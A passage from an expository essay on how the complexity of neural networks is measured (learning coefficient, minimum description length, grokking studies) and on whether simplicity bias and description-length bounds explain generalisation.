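Unlike the weight norm, this measure does not change when rescaling the weights leaves the function unchanged. But it counts linear pieces and ignores the length of each piece's formula. Any single linear formula scores 1, whether its coefficients are all 1 or a million random digits. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of pieces by the size of one piece, but this brings back the problem of measuring that size. The result also depends on the choice of layer. They measured from the network's first hidden layer to its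 output. When they started from other layers, the number levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later change.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how precisely one has to set the weights. Suppose training has ended at a low point of the loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. For small $\varepsilon$,

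$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the permitted loss divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so it takes $\lambda$ more bits to pick out a setting that is good enough.

For example, if the extra loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the good settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, so that the extra loss is just $w_1^2$, the good settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. With $d$ weights and an extra loss that grows quadratically in every direction, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Networks have many redundant weights, so their $\lambda$ is less than $d/2$.

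Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this to description length. They prove that, if the network can represent the true source of the data, there is a two-part code for $n$ examples that takes about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits more than a code based on the true source. With $\lambda = 50$ and a million examples, that is about 1,000 bits. They also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models, by rounding the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed a finer grid to stay within that limit. Over much of training the relation was linear, and the fit explained 98% of the variation.

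That is strong evidence that $\lambda$ and compressibility are correlated in these models. However, nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large language model. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights near their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimate is sensitive to the procedure's settings.

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* objects that a low $\lambda$ need not mean a simple function. In an artificial example, a machine with one weight $a$ computes $(1-a^2)\,g(x)$, where $g$ is a long, irregular function. The machine computes $g$ at $a = 0$ and the zero function at $a = 1$. An error of 0.1 in $a$ changes the output by 1% of $g$ near $a = 0$, but by about 20% of $g$ near $a = 1$. With squared error as the loss, $\lambda$ is 1/4 for $g$ and 1/2 for the zero function, so the more complicated function has the lower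 $\lambda$ because it requires less precision in $a$.

In the discussion below the post, Daniel Murfet, one of Urdshals's co-authors, accepted that such machines are possible, but replied that $\lambda$ measures how complex something is to represent within a given model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is meant to be independent of any model. Both sides expect a low $\lambda$ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, though the mathematics alone does not guarantee it. This resolution is fair for people who study training, but $\lambda$ can be used in place of $C(h)$ only if someone shows that the two agree for the network in question.

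In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks of various widths to add numbers. All the networks learned to generalise, but their final learning coefficient $\lambda$ grew in proportion to their width. Networks that solve the same task equally well can therefore have very different learning coefficients.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

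Researchers can also make complexity part of the training objective instead of measuring it afterwards. Nur Lan, Roni Katzir and colleagues did this in 2022 with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a memory of it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, from the same group, extends the method to harder tasks and compares it with ordinary regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting.

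The code lists every unit and connection in the network and writes each weight as a fraction. The objective is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the data given the network. The alternatives were a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1), a penalty on their squares (L2), and no penalty but a limit on the network's encoded length of three times that of a known good network.

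Each task was to predict the next symbol in strings from an artificial language. One language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others contain correctly nested brackets of one or two kinds, sums such as ((1+1)+1), or a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, the researchers put one copy of a "golden" network, which was correct or very nearly so, into a population of random networks. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly altered the networks and kept those with better scores. The percentages below show how far the selected network's loss was from the theoretical optimum on a test set of all strings up to a certain length, which can include training strings.

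| Language | Golden network, bits | MDL network, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
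| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The MDL objective gave the best result in every language. With the other objectives, the search replaced a correct network with a longer one that fitted the training strings better. Ordinary training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, also moved away from the golden networks when it started from them.

The MDL objective did not always keep the correct network either. For two kinds of bracket, it replaced the golden network with one that was 252 bits shorter and needed only 9 more bits to encode the training data. The total description was shorter, but the new network predicts slightly worse. In the English fragment, the selected network gave zero probability to some correct continuations. So the shortest total description of a limited sample can merely approximate the rule, even when the exact rule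 is among the candidates.

The experiments test whether an objective favours a correct solution that is already present, which is an easier test than finding one from scratch. The networks were also tiny. Gradient descent cannot use the MDL objective directly, because weights are coded as fractions and the code length jumps as a weight changes. The genetic search used instead needed about 250 processor cores for up to two days.

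The approach has also worked for networks that store pictures as memories and answer with the closest one. Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, trained such networks on noisy copies of digits drawn on a 9 × 9 grid. The networks stored the noisy copies themselves when there was no limit, but with the MDL objective they usually stored one clean picture per digit, except when there were many copies and a lot of noise.

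### Complexity during grokking

Researchers can test these measures on grokking, because the same network first memorises and later generalises. DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. For addition, the training set contained 20% of the 12,769 possible equations. The networks fitted their training examples within a few hundred steps, but one run did not generalise until about step 100,000.

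Memorising the training set means storing about 2,554 answers at 6.8 bits each, or roughly 17,400 bits. The rule for addition has the same length however many equations there are. If the network first memorises the answers and then replaces them with the rule, a good measure of its complexity should rise and then fall during training.

It does, by several measures. *Less is More* (2025) adds another case to the networks of DeMoss, Liu and Cullen. It tracks the local dimension of a network's internal representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary around a typical point.

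| Study | Measure | Arithmetic task | Before generalisation | As the network generalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues | Compressed size | Four operations modulo 113 | Rises | Falls |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear mapping number | Addition modulo 31 | Rises | Falls |
| Cullen and colleagues | Learning coefficient | Addition modulo 53 | Rises to a peak | Falls |
| *Less is More* | Local dimension | Addition modulo 197 | Rises | Falls |
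| Bakhtiarifard and colleagues | Structure in the weights | Remainders modulo 97 | Stays high | Falls |

In Liu and colleagues' addition task, the network had memorised its examples by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. Between those steps, the linear mapping number fell steadily, almost in proportion to the test loss. In another of their tasks, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, the linear mapping number fell to about 15, rose to about 20 and fell again. They suggest that the network switched between two correct methods, one that handles three cases for each digit and one that handles four, since 5 × 3 is 15 and 5 × 4 is 20. This is a plausible guess, but they did not look inside the network to confirm it.

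The last row probably shows no rise because of how complexity was measured. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compare the weights with random numbers, and an untrained network's weights are random numbers, so its complexity starts at the maximum. DeMoss and colleagues discard any detail that does not affect the loss, which leaves very little of an untrained network to measure. The same difference may explain a more serious disagreement about Pythia. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues find that its complexity falls during training, while Urdshals and colleagues estimate that its learning coefficient rises.

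Runs that never generalise make a useful comparison. DeMoss and colleagues found that complexity stayed high in networks trained without regularisation, which never generalised. But regularisation can make weights easier to compress, so the difference in complexity may not be due to generalisation alone. *Less is More* changed the amount of training data instead. With 10% or 15% of the equations, the networks did not generalise in the time allowed, and their local dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat.

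DeMoss and colleagues propose that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism of grokking. The timing of the fall does not settle this, because the linear mapping number falls before generalisation is complete, while the measure of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues falls only once the loss on new examples has reached zero, after about 1,000 passes through the data. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that, in modular addition, the compressibility of the final networks was related to their training loss but not to their test loss.

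The theory behind the learning coefficient does not straightforwardly predict the fall either. Cullen and colleagues used a network with 1,024 hidden units, and their formulas put its $\lambda$ at no more than 27,136 for a memorising solution and at 80,896 for a typical generalising one. By these formulas, the generalising solution is simpler only if the trained network effectively uses fewer than about 344 of its units. They allow for this possibility, but the observed fall is better evidence than the general formula.

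### How large a network must be to grok

Grokking may be memorisation followed by simplification, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) shows that a network large enough to memorise its training set does not always grok. Song and Ye first trained small transformers on random labels and found that they could store about 0.785 bits per weight. Memorising half the equations for division modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits, so it should need about 55,000 weights. But networks somewhat larger than this generalised immediately, without memorising first.

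Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. For each network size, they measured how long it took to generalise on the real task and how long it took to memorise random labels with the same amount of information. Memorising takes longer when the labels fill more of the network's capacity. Their fitted curve gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of that capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small networks therefore generalise before they finish memorising. Larger networks memorise faster and finish memorising first, so the delay appears.

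Ranking ten prime moduli by the network size at which the two times were equal gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. Their formulas also implied that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Some sizes still showed a delay in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. The limit is specific to their set-up, since *Less is More* reports grokking on addition modulo 197.

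The definition of understanding should therefore not require complexity to rise and then fall, because a small network may find the rule without first memorising the data. Which solution appears first depends on how quickly training can reach it, and the shorter solution may take longer to reach.

### Complexity depends on the language

All these measures depend on a choice, such as the compression program, the code for fractions, the layer or the network's design. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much. The invariance theorem holds that for any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hypothesis $h$,

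$$|K_A(h) - K_B(h)| \leq c.$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter for $A$ in language $B$. Putting the interpreter in front of any program in $A$ gives a program in $B$, so $K_B(h)$ is at most $K_A(h)$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so it hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can outweigh the differences between short ones. Suppose that the shortest programs in language $A$ take 20 bits for the background rule and 200 for the shape rule. Suppose also that in language $B$, the program 1 computes the shape rule, and a program that starts with 0 runs the rest as a program in $A$. The shape rule then takes one bit in $B$ and the background rule takes 21. This reverses their order, although $B$ can do everything $A$ can and almost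 every other program is only one bit longer.

A network that has already learned about animal outlines is a realistic version of $B$, since a few examples may be enough to specify the shape rule. We could insist on a language with no special knowledge of animals, but we would need a reason to prefer that language, and the theorem does not supply one.

The theorem does not even cover many practical measures, because it applies only to exact descriptions in general-purpose languages. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that it does not apply if one first discards information, for example by keeping only the sign of each weight. It also does not limit how much a file compressor and a count of linear pieces can disagree, since neither is a general-purpose language.

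Large differences in program length are much less likely to depend on the choice of language. Suppose each interpreter between two languages takes 10,000 bits, and the shortest program for the table of animal pictures takes 60,000 bits in one of them. In the other language the table still takes at least 50,000 bits, while neither rule takes more than 10,200. The table therefore needs a far longer program than either rule in both languages, but which rule has the shorter program may depend on the language.

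## Whether trained networks favour simple functions

Most functions that fit a training set are complex and fail on new examples, yet trained networks usually generalise well. Many researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at simple functions among those that fit.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025). Mingard, Rees and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could estimate how likely an untrained network is to compute a given function.

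### Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs

In this task, a network receives seven bits, each zero or one, and outputs a single bit. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so listing the 128 outputs in a fixed order describes a function completely. With two bits instead of seven, the order is 00, 01, 10, 11, and the function "exactly one bit is 1" becomes the string 0110. With seven bits, there are $2^{128}$ such strings, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

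The complexity $C(h)$ of a function is here the Lempel-Ziv complexity of its string, a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The method reads the string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it no longer matches anything earlier in the string. More pieces mean higher complexity. The string 010101… has only three pieces (0, 1 and a long remainder that repeats the beginning), while a random string of 128 bits has roughly twenty.

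The score depends on the order of the inputs, so scrambling them would make a regular function look irregular. Mingard and colleagues reply that describing the scrambled order would take extra bits. They also point out that other measures, such as the number of operations in a function's logical formula, correlate well with this score.

### A prior from random weights

Before training, developers set a network's weights at random, and the network already computes some function. The prior over functions is the probability of each function under these random draws:

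$$\Pr(h) = \text{the probability that a network with random weights computes } h.$$

A very small network shows why this prior can be so uneven. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is positive. With seven inputs, it answers 0 to everything exactly when all seven weights are negative, which happens once in $2^7 = 128$ draws. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, that function would come up once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ draws. A random perceptron of this kind is also provably equally likely to give any possible number of 1s. Far fewer functions have almost no 1s than have about half, so each function with almost no 1s gets a much larger share of the probability.

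The main experiments used networks with ten hidden layers of 40 units, which can express every one of the $2^{128}$ functions. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights 100 million times and recorded the function each time. The probabilities were consistent with an upper limit that falls exponentially with complexity,

$$\Pr(h) \lesssim 2^{-a\,C(h) + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $h$.

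This is only an upper limit, so simple functions can still be rare even though common ones must be simple. In a version with five inputs, the string 1001 repeated eight times never appeared in 100 million draws, although it is simple. Networks therefore favour some simple functions over others, and a low Lempel-Ziv score does not guarantee that a network will find a function easily.

### Offsetting the number of complex functions

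A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to make any difference, because the number of functions with complexity $C$ grows roughly as $2^C$. Each extra bit doubles the number of functions. To find the probability that a random network has complexity $C$, we multiply the number of functions by the probability of each. If the probability of each falls as $2^{-C}$, the two cancel:

$$2^C \times 2^{-C} = 1.$$

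A random network is then about as likely to be simple as complex. If the prior is slightly weaker and falls as $2^{-0.9C}$, multiplying it by the roughly $2^C$ functions of complexity $C$ gives $2^{0.1C}$, so a complexity 100 bits higher is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely. Each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one, but complex functions are now more probable as a group.

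To show that the bias towards simple functions matters, researchers need to vary it and see whether generalisation changes. Earlier work mostly had no way to do this, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias in networks whose units apply the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution and changed its spread, $\sigma_w$. Above a spread of about 1, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. With infinite depth and width and an ever larger spread, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated and every function is equally likely.

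At a spread of 1, the prior over complexity was nearly flat, as expected from the cancellation. At a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. The average probability is only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, however, so each of these simple functions would come up about once in 30 trillion draws. Random networks with the larger spread therefore almost always computed complex functions.

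Both kinds of network then learned target functions from 64 of the 128 inputs and were tested on the other 64. $2^{64}$ functions, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$, fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks among them uniformly does no better than guessing. On simple targets, the networks with a spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than the chaotic networks, which had a spread of 8. The function that the networks with a spread of 1 found most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas the chaotic networks usually found functions more complex than the target. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

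A further experiment discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. The uniform learner's error grew steadily as the limit rose above the complexity of the target. The error of the networks with a spread of 1 hardly changed, since they rarely found complex functions. After training on 100 inputs, none of 10,000 sampled solutions had a complexity much above 70 when the spread was 1, and none much below 70 when it was 8.

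These results support a causal role for the bias, but the spread of the initial weights can also affect how training proceeds. A better test is to measure the prior before training and check whether it alone predicts which functions the networks learn.

### Predicting the result of training

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. A function that gets any training example wrong is ruled out, and the functions that remain keep their relative prior probabilities. A function with error rate $R(h)$ over all the inputs gets $n$ random training examples right with probability about $(1-R(h))^n$. Averaged over training sets, its probability after seeing the data is therefore roughly

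$$\Pr(h \mid n \text{ examples}) \propto \Pr(h)\,\big(1-R(h)\big)^n.$$

The first factor depends on the network but not on the data, and the reverse is true of the second factor, the likelihood.

For example, a function that is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs has $R(h) = 1/8$. With 16 training examples, its likelihood is $(7/8)^{16}$, or about 0.12. If the prior falls as $2^{-C}$, the function is then as probable as the true one when it is about 3 bits simpler. With 64 examples, the likelihood is about 0.0002, and the function has to be about 12 bits simpler. An oversimplified function can therefore be more probable than the true one when there is little data, but more data make this less likely.

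Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the formula for all $2^{128}$ functions, so they grouped the functions by complexity. For each level of complexity, they averaged the likelihood of the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied the average by the level's prior probability. They compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs with different starting weights and training sets. The predictions matched the main features of the results for three targets, several training set sizes, and both spreads. Using one or fifty functions per level instead of five made little difference.

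This is impressive because the calculation uses no information about the training method. However, it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, not exactly which function a network will learn. It also requires knowing the target function, so it can explain results on known functions but cannot replace a test when the target is unknown.

The researchers could not repeat the whole calculation for images. They trained wider networks of the same type on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, and measured complexity by estimating the density of boundaries between classes. A larger spread again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. When they mislabelled 25% or 50% of the digits, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets.

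### The activation function

The contrast between the two spreads depended on the activation function, which is the function each unit applies to its total. The contrast appeared only in networks that use tanh. Networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, kept almost the same bias at every spread.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, fed them a grid of two-dimensional inputs and drew the outputs as greyscale images. They scored each image by how much fine detail it contained, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. ReLU networks almost always produced smooth images, whatever their depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the images became much more complex as depth or weight size increased.

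Other common components also affect the bias. Residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, lowered complexity to some of the lowest levels observed for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, removed the effect of weight size on complexity. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. The number of units in a layer had no effect. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between coarse and fine detail. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. It could be trained but was useless in practice.

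Simplicity bias is therefore a property of particular designs, not of neural networks in general. In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the usual designs have the right amount of this bias. They used a search to find an activation function instead of choosing one themselves. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted its curve to improve accuracy on held-out data.

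The search for better activation functions improved picture classification very little. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth curve very similar to GeLU, which is already widely used. But when a network had to output the digit in a picture as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activations worked clearly better and the resulting functions were more complex. The best bias therefore depended on the form of the answer, even when the pictures and labels were the same.

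Across 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data with a series of sharp yes-or-no questions. Networks with learned activations closed the gap. Accuracy peaked at a low complexity on some of the datasets and at a higher one on others. In modular addition, a network with a learned activation generalised about ten times as fast as one with ReLU, and grokking practically disappeared. A single activation function learned for 22 arithmetic tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

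The networks were small, and the search optimised accuracy, not complexity. On one set of images, networks with different activations had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so changes in the simplicity of the functions cannot explain all the improvements.

### Different image tasks

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, examined larger networks, the image encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Their measure separates each picture into coarse detail, such as broad patches of light and dark, and fine detail, such as thin lines and grain. They gradually blend only the coarse detail of one picture into another and add up the changes in the network's output, then do the same with the fine detail. The ratio of the two sensitivities,

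$$\frac{S_{\text{coarse}}}{S_{\text{fine}}},$$

is higher when the network responds relatively more to coarse detail, which they interpret as a stronger simplicity bias.

They adjusted the bias by smoothing the network's ReLU function and then trained the network further on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for one encoder, ResNet-50. The second column of results is an average over the original test set and two newer ones, including the one that Recht and colleagues built. The last column is the accuracy on pictures that an attacker has changed very slightly to cause mistakes.

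| Activation | Coarse-to-fine ratio | Average accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 1.59 | 90.74% | 41.21% |
| Slightly smoothed | 2.01 | 91.04% | 40.68% |
| More smoothed | 2.24 | 91.79% | 28.07% |
| Smoothed further | 2.39 | 92.05% | 26.59% |

Networks with a stronger bias were slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures but much less resistant to this attack. On wildlife-camera photographs, which contain more fine detail, the best result came with only slight smoothing. A different type of encoder, which already had a higher ratio, did best on these photographs when its bias was weaker than usual.

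The gains on ordinary pictures are small, and smoothing an activation function may change more than simplicity. The choice of measure also matters, because the same encoder's bias hardly changed on an older measure. That measure, based on how much the output varies between two whole pictures, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

### The features a network relies on

The parts of a network's function can also be simple or complex. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) extracted 10,000 features from near the end of a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that responds to something in a picture. They counted a feature as simple if a linear formula could recover it from the network's early layers, and as complex if this became possible only near the end. The simple features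 included those for grass, sky and straight lines, and the most complex included those for whiskers and insect legs.

After the first pass through the training data, the features important to the network's decisions were as likely to be complex as simple. By the end of training, its decisions depended mainly on simpler features. The more complex a feature was, the later in training it generally became readable, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, as the network came to compute them in earlier layers.

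The bias in this network therefore developed during training, whereas Mingard and colleagues found theirs in random weights. The two findings are compatible because a function that the network computes in its last layers can have a short description, even though Fel and colleagues' measure would count its features as complex. They studied only one network, and they warn that their measure may overestimate the complexity of features early in training.

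### Architecture or gradient descent

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from a network's architecture and how much from gradient descent. A thought experiment called guess and check separates the two by drawing random weights repeatedly until the network fits every training example. This procedure does not select among the weights that fit, so if it generalises as well as gradient descent, the bias must come from the architecture. The explanation would be that simple functions occupy most of the space of weights that fit, which is known as the volume hypothesis.

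*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), an earlier paper by members of the same Oxford group, supports the view that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. It compared how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, and random sampling arrived at particular functions. Among functions that fit the data, the probabilities under random sampling ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few most probable ones. For realistic networks, however, the researchers had to calculate these probabilities from mathematical approximations to very wide networks, because guess and check would take far too long.

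Direct experiments gave conflicting results. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disputed this after comparing the two methods on small training sets. Making networks wider improved generalisation with SGD but not with guess and check, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Making networks deeper worsened generalisation similarly with both methods, which they attribute to the architecture.

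Theorems now support both sides. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, when the true table is built from a small number of patterns. It proves that, for several activation functions including tanh, guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until the training data are no help. Gradient descent still does well. For networks without an activation function, the paper proves that guess and check improves with depth, until it is perfect.

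Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data. A large network of width $W$ and depth $D$ can contain a copy of it in an enormous number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can vary without affecting the answer. Random weights that fit $n$ examples are therefore likely to compute something close to the small network's function, with an error of at most about

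$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network has about $W^2 D$ weights, so this limit is smaller than one proportional to the number of weights by a factor of $W/(wd)$. With $w = 10$, $d = 5$ and $W = 1{,}000$, that is a factor of 20.

This theorem does not contradict the one about wide networks. Its limit grows with $W$, so for a fixed amount of data it eventually exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The amount of data may also explain the conflicting experiments. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that earlier studies had used training sets of very different sizes. They used networks with binary weights to estimate what random sampling would find at intermediate sizes. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew.

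The strongest version of the volume hypothesis, that training is equivalent to random sampling, is probably false for real networks, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) concedes. The paper suggests that the architecture makes simple functions abundant, and the optimiser finds weights that fit the data without strongly favouring unusual ones. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Changing only the activation function can change which functions the same optimiser finds, so the architecture matters. But gradient descent adds a useful bias of its own, at least in wide networks with little data.

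### Differences between architectures

Mingard and colleagues' results address why networks with so many weights generalise at all. They treat why one network generalises better than another as a separate question. For instance, they do not claim that their prior explains why training with small batches of examples instead of large ones can improve accuracy by up to 5%. They also expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the optimiser introduces.

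In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, Louis, one of the paper's four authors, says the findings are too broad to fully explain why some architectures perform better than others on particular data, and suggests looking for additional biases that match symmetries in the data. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so they can use what they learned from cows in the right half of photographs to recognise a cow in the left half.

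## Whether simplicity gives a reason to expect generalisation

A preference for simple functions helps a network generalise only if simple functions are more likely to predict new examples correctly. Several theorems connect simplicity with generalisation, but simplicity plays a smaller part in their proofs than one might expect. These theorems all concern new examples from the same source as the training data.

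### The description-length bound

We start with a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone has looked at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, in its one-sided form, limits the chance that its error rate on $n$ training examples, $\hat{R}(h)$, is much lower than its true risk:

$$\Pr\big[R_P(h) \geq \hat{R}(h) + t\big] \leq e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This does not apply directly to a trained network, because training selects the hypothesis for its low error on those same examples. We need a guarantee that holds for every hypothesis at once, including whichever one training selects. We can get one using the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their probabilities. If we accept a total probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, we can divide $\delta$ among the hypotheses, and the shares need not be equal.

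Description lengths are one way to set the shares. Suppose every hypothesis has a description of $C(h)$ bits, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit, the tosses spell out the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-C(h)}$. A sequence of tosses can begin with at most one description, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and we can give $h$ the share $\delta\,2^{-C(h)}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to this share and solving for $t$ gives the description-length bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

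$$R_P(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, presents this proof and applies the bound to neural networks. With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the second term has these values:

| Length of the hypothesis in bits | Largest gap between true risk and training error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 points |
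| 200 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 8.3 points |
| 10,000 | 26.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | No guarantee (the formula gives 263 points) |

The bound is an upper limit on the true risk, so a high bound is not evidence of a high risk. Suppose the 20-bit background rule misclassifies 5% of the training pictures and the 200-bit shape rule misclassifies 1%. With 1,000 pictures, the bounds are about 14% for the background rule and 28% for the shape rule. With 50,000 pictures, they are 6.3% and 4.8%. The shape rule is more accurate in both cases, but with only 1,000 pictures the background rule has the lower bound because it is shorter.

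The proof requires only that the shares add up to at most $\delta$ and are fixed before anyone sees the data. It doesn't assume that short hypotheses are more likely to be true. We could write down an enormous table of labels today and give it a one-bit name. If it then matched 50,000 new labels, it would have a better guarantee than any 20-bit rule, and this would be justified because we had predicted the labels in advance. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the guarantee as depending on the preference given to each hypothesis, and treats short descriptions as one simple way to express a preference.

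The shares can also be equal. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) consider picking the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate with 99% confidence that the chosen model's error on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on new ones, whether or not the models are simple.

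The bound holds whether or not the world is simple, but it is useful only when a hypothesis with a short description fits the data. If the labels are random coin tosses, the bound still holds but guarantees nothing of interest.

### Occam and anti-Occam algorithms

In 1987 Blumer and colleagues used similar reasoning to define what they called an Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, set out the definition. The algorithm receives $m$ examples, labelled without errors by an unknown target function $f$ whose description takes $\ell(f)$ bits. It must run in a time that grows only polynomially with the data, and it must return a hypothesis that fits every example and has a length of at most

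$$\ell(f)^c\, m^\alpha \text{ bits}, \qquad c \geq 1,\quad 0 \leq \alpha < 1.$$

Requiring $\alpha$ to be below 1 rules out memorising, since a table of the examples grows in proportion to $m$. For example, let $\ell(f)$ be 10 bits, $c$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 1/2. With 10,000 examples the hypothesis may take 1,000 bits, so there are about $2^{1000}$ candidates. A hypothesis that errs on more than 10% of new examples fits all 10,000 with probability below $0.9^{10{,}000}$. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of any such hypothesis fitting is less than one in $10^{150}$, so a hypothesis that fits will almost certainly have an error of at most 10%. With 1,000 examples the limit is 316 bits and the same product is far above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

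An Occam algorithm does not have to find the shortest hypothesis that fits the data. Blumer and colleagues relaxed that requirement because finding the shortest is NP-hard for some hypothesis classes, so no efficient method is known. Like the argument about lookup tables, the theorem therefore supports limiting a hypothesis's length, but not requiring the shortest one.

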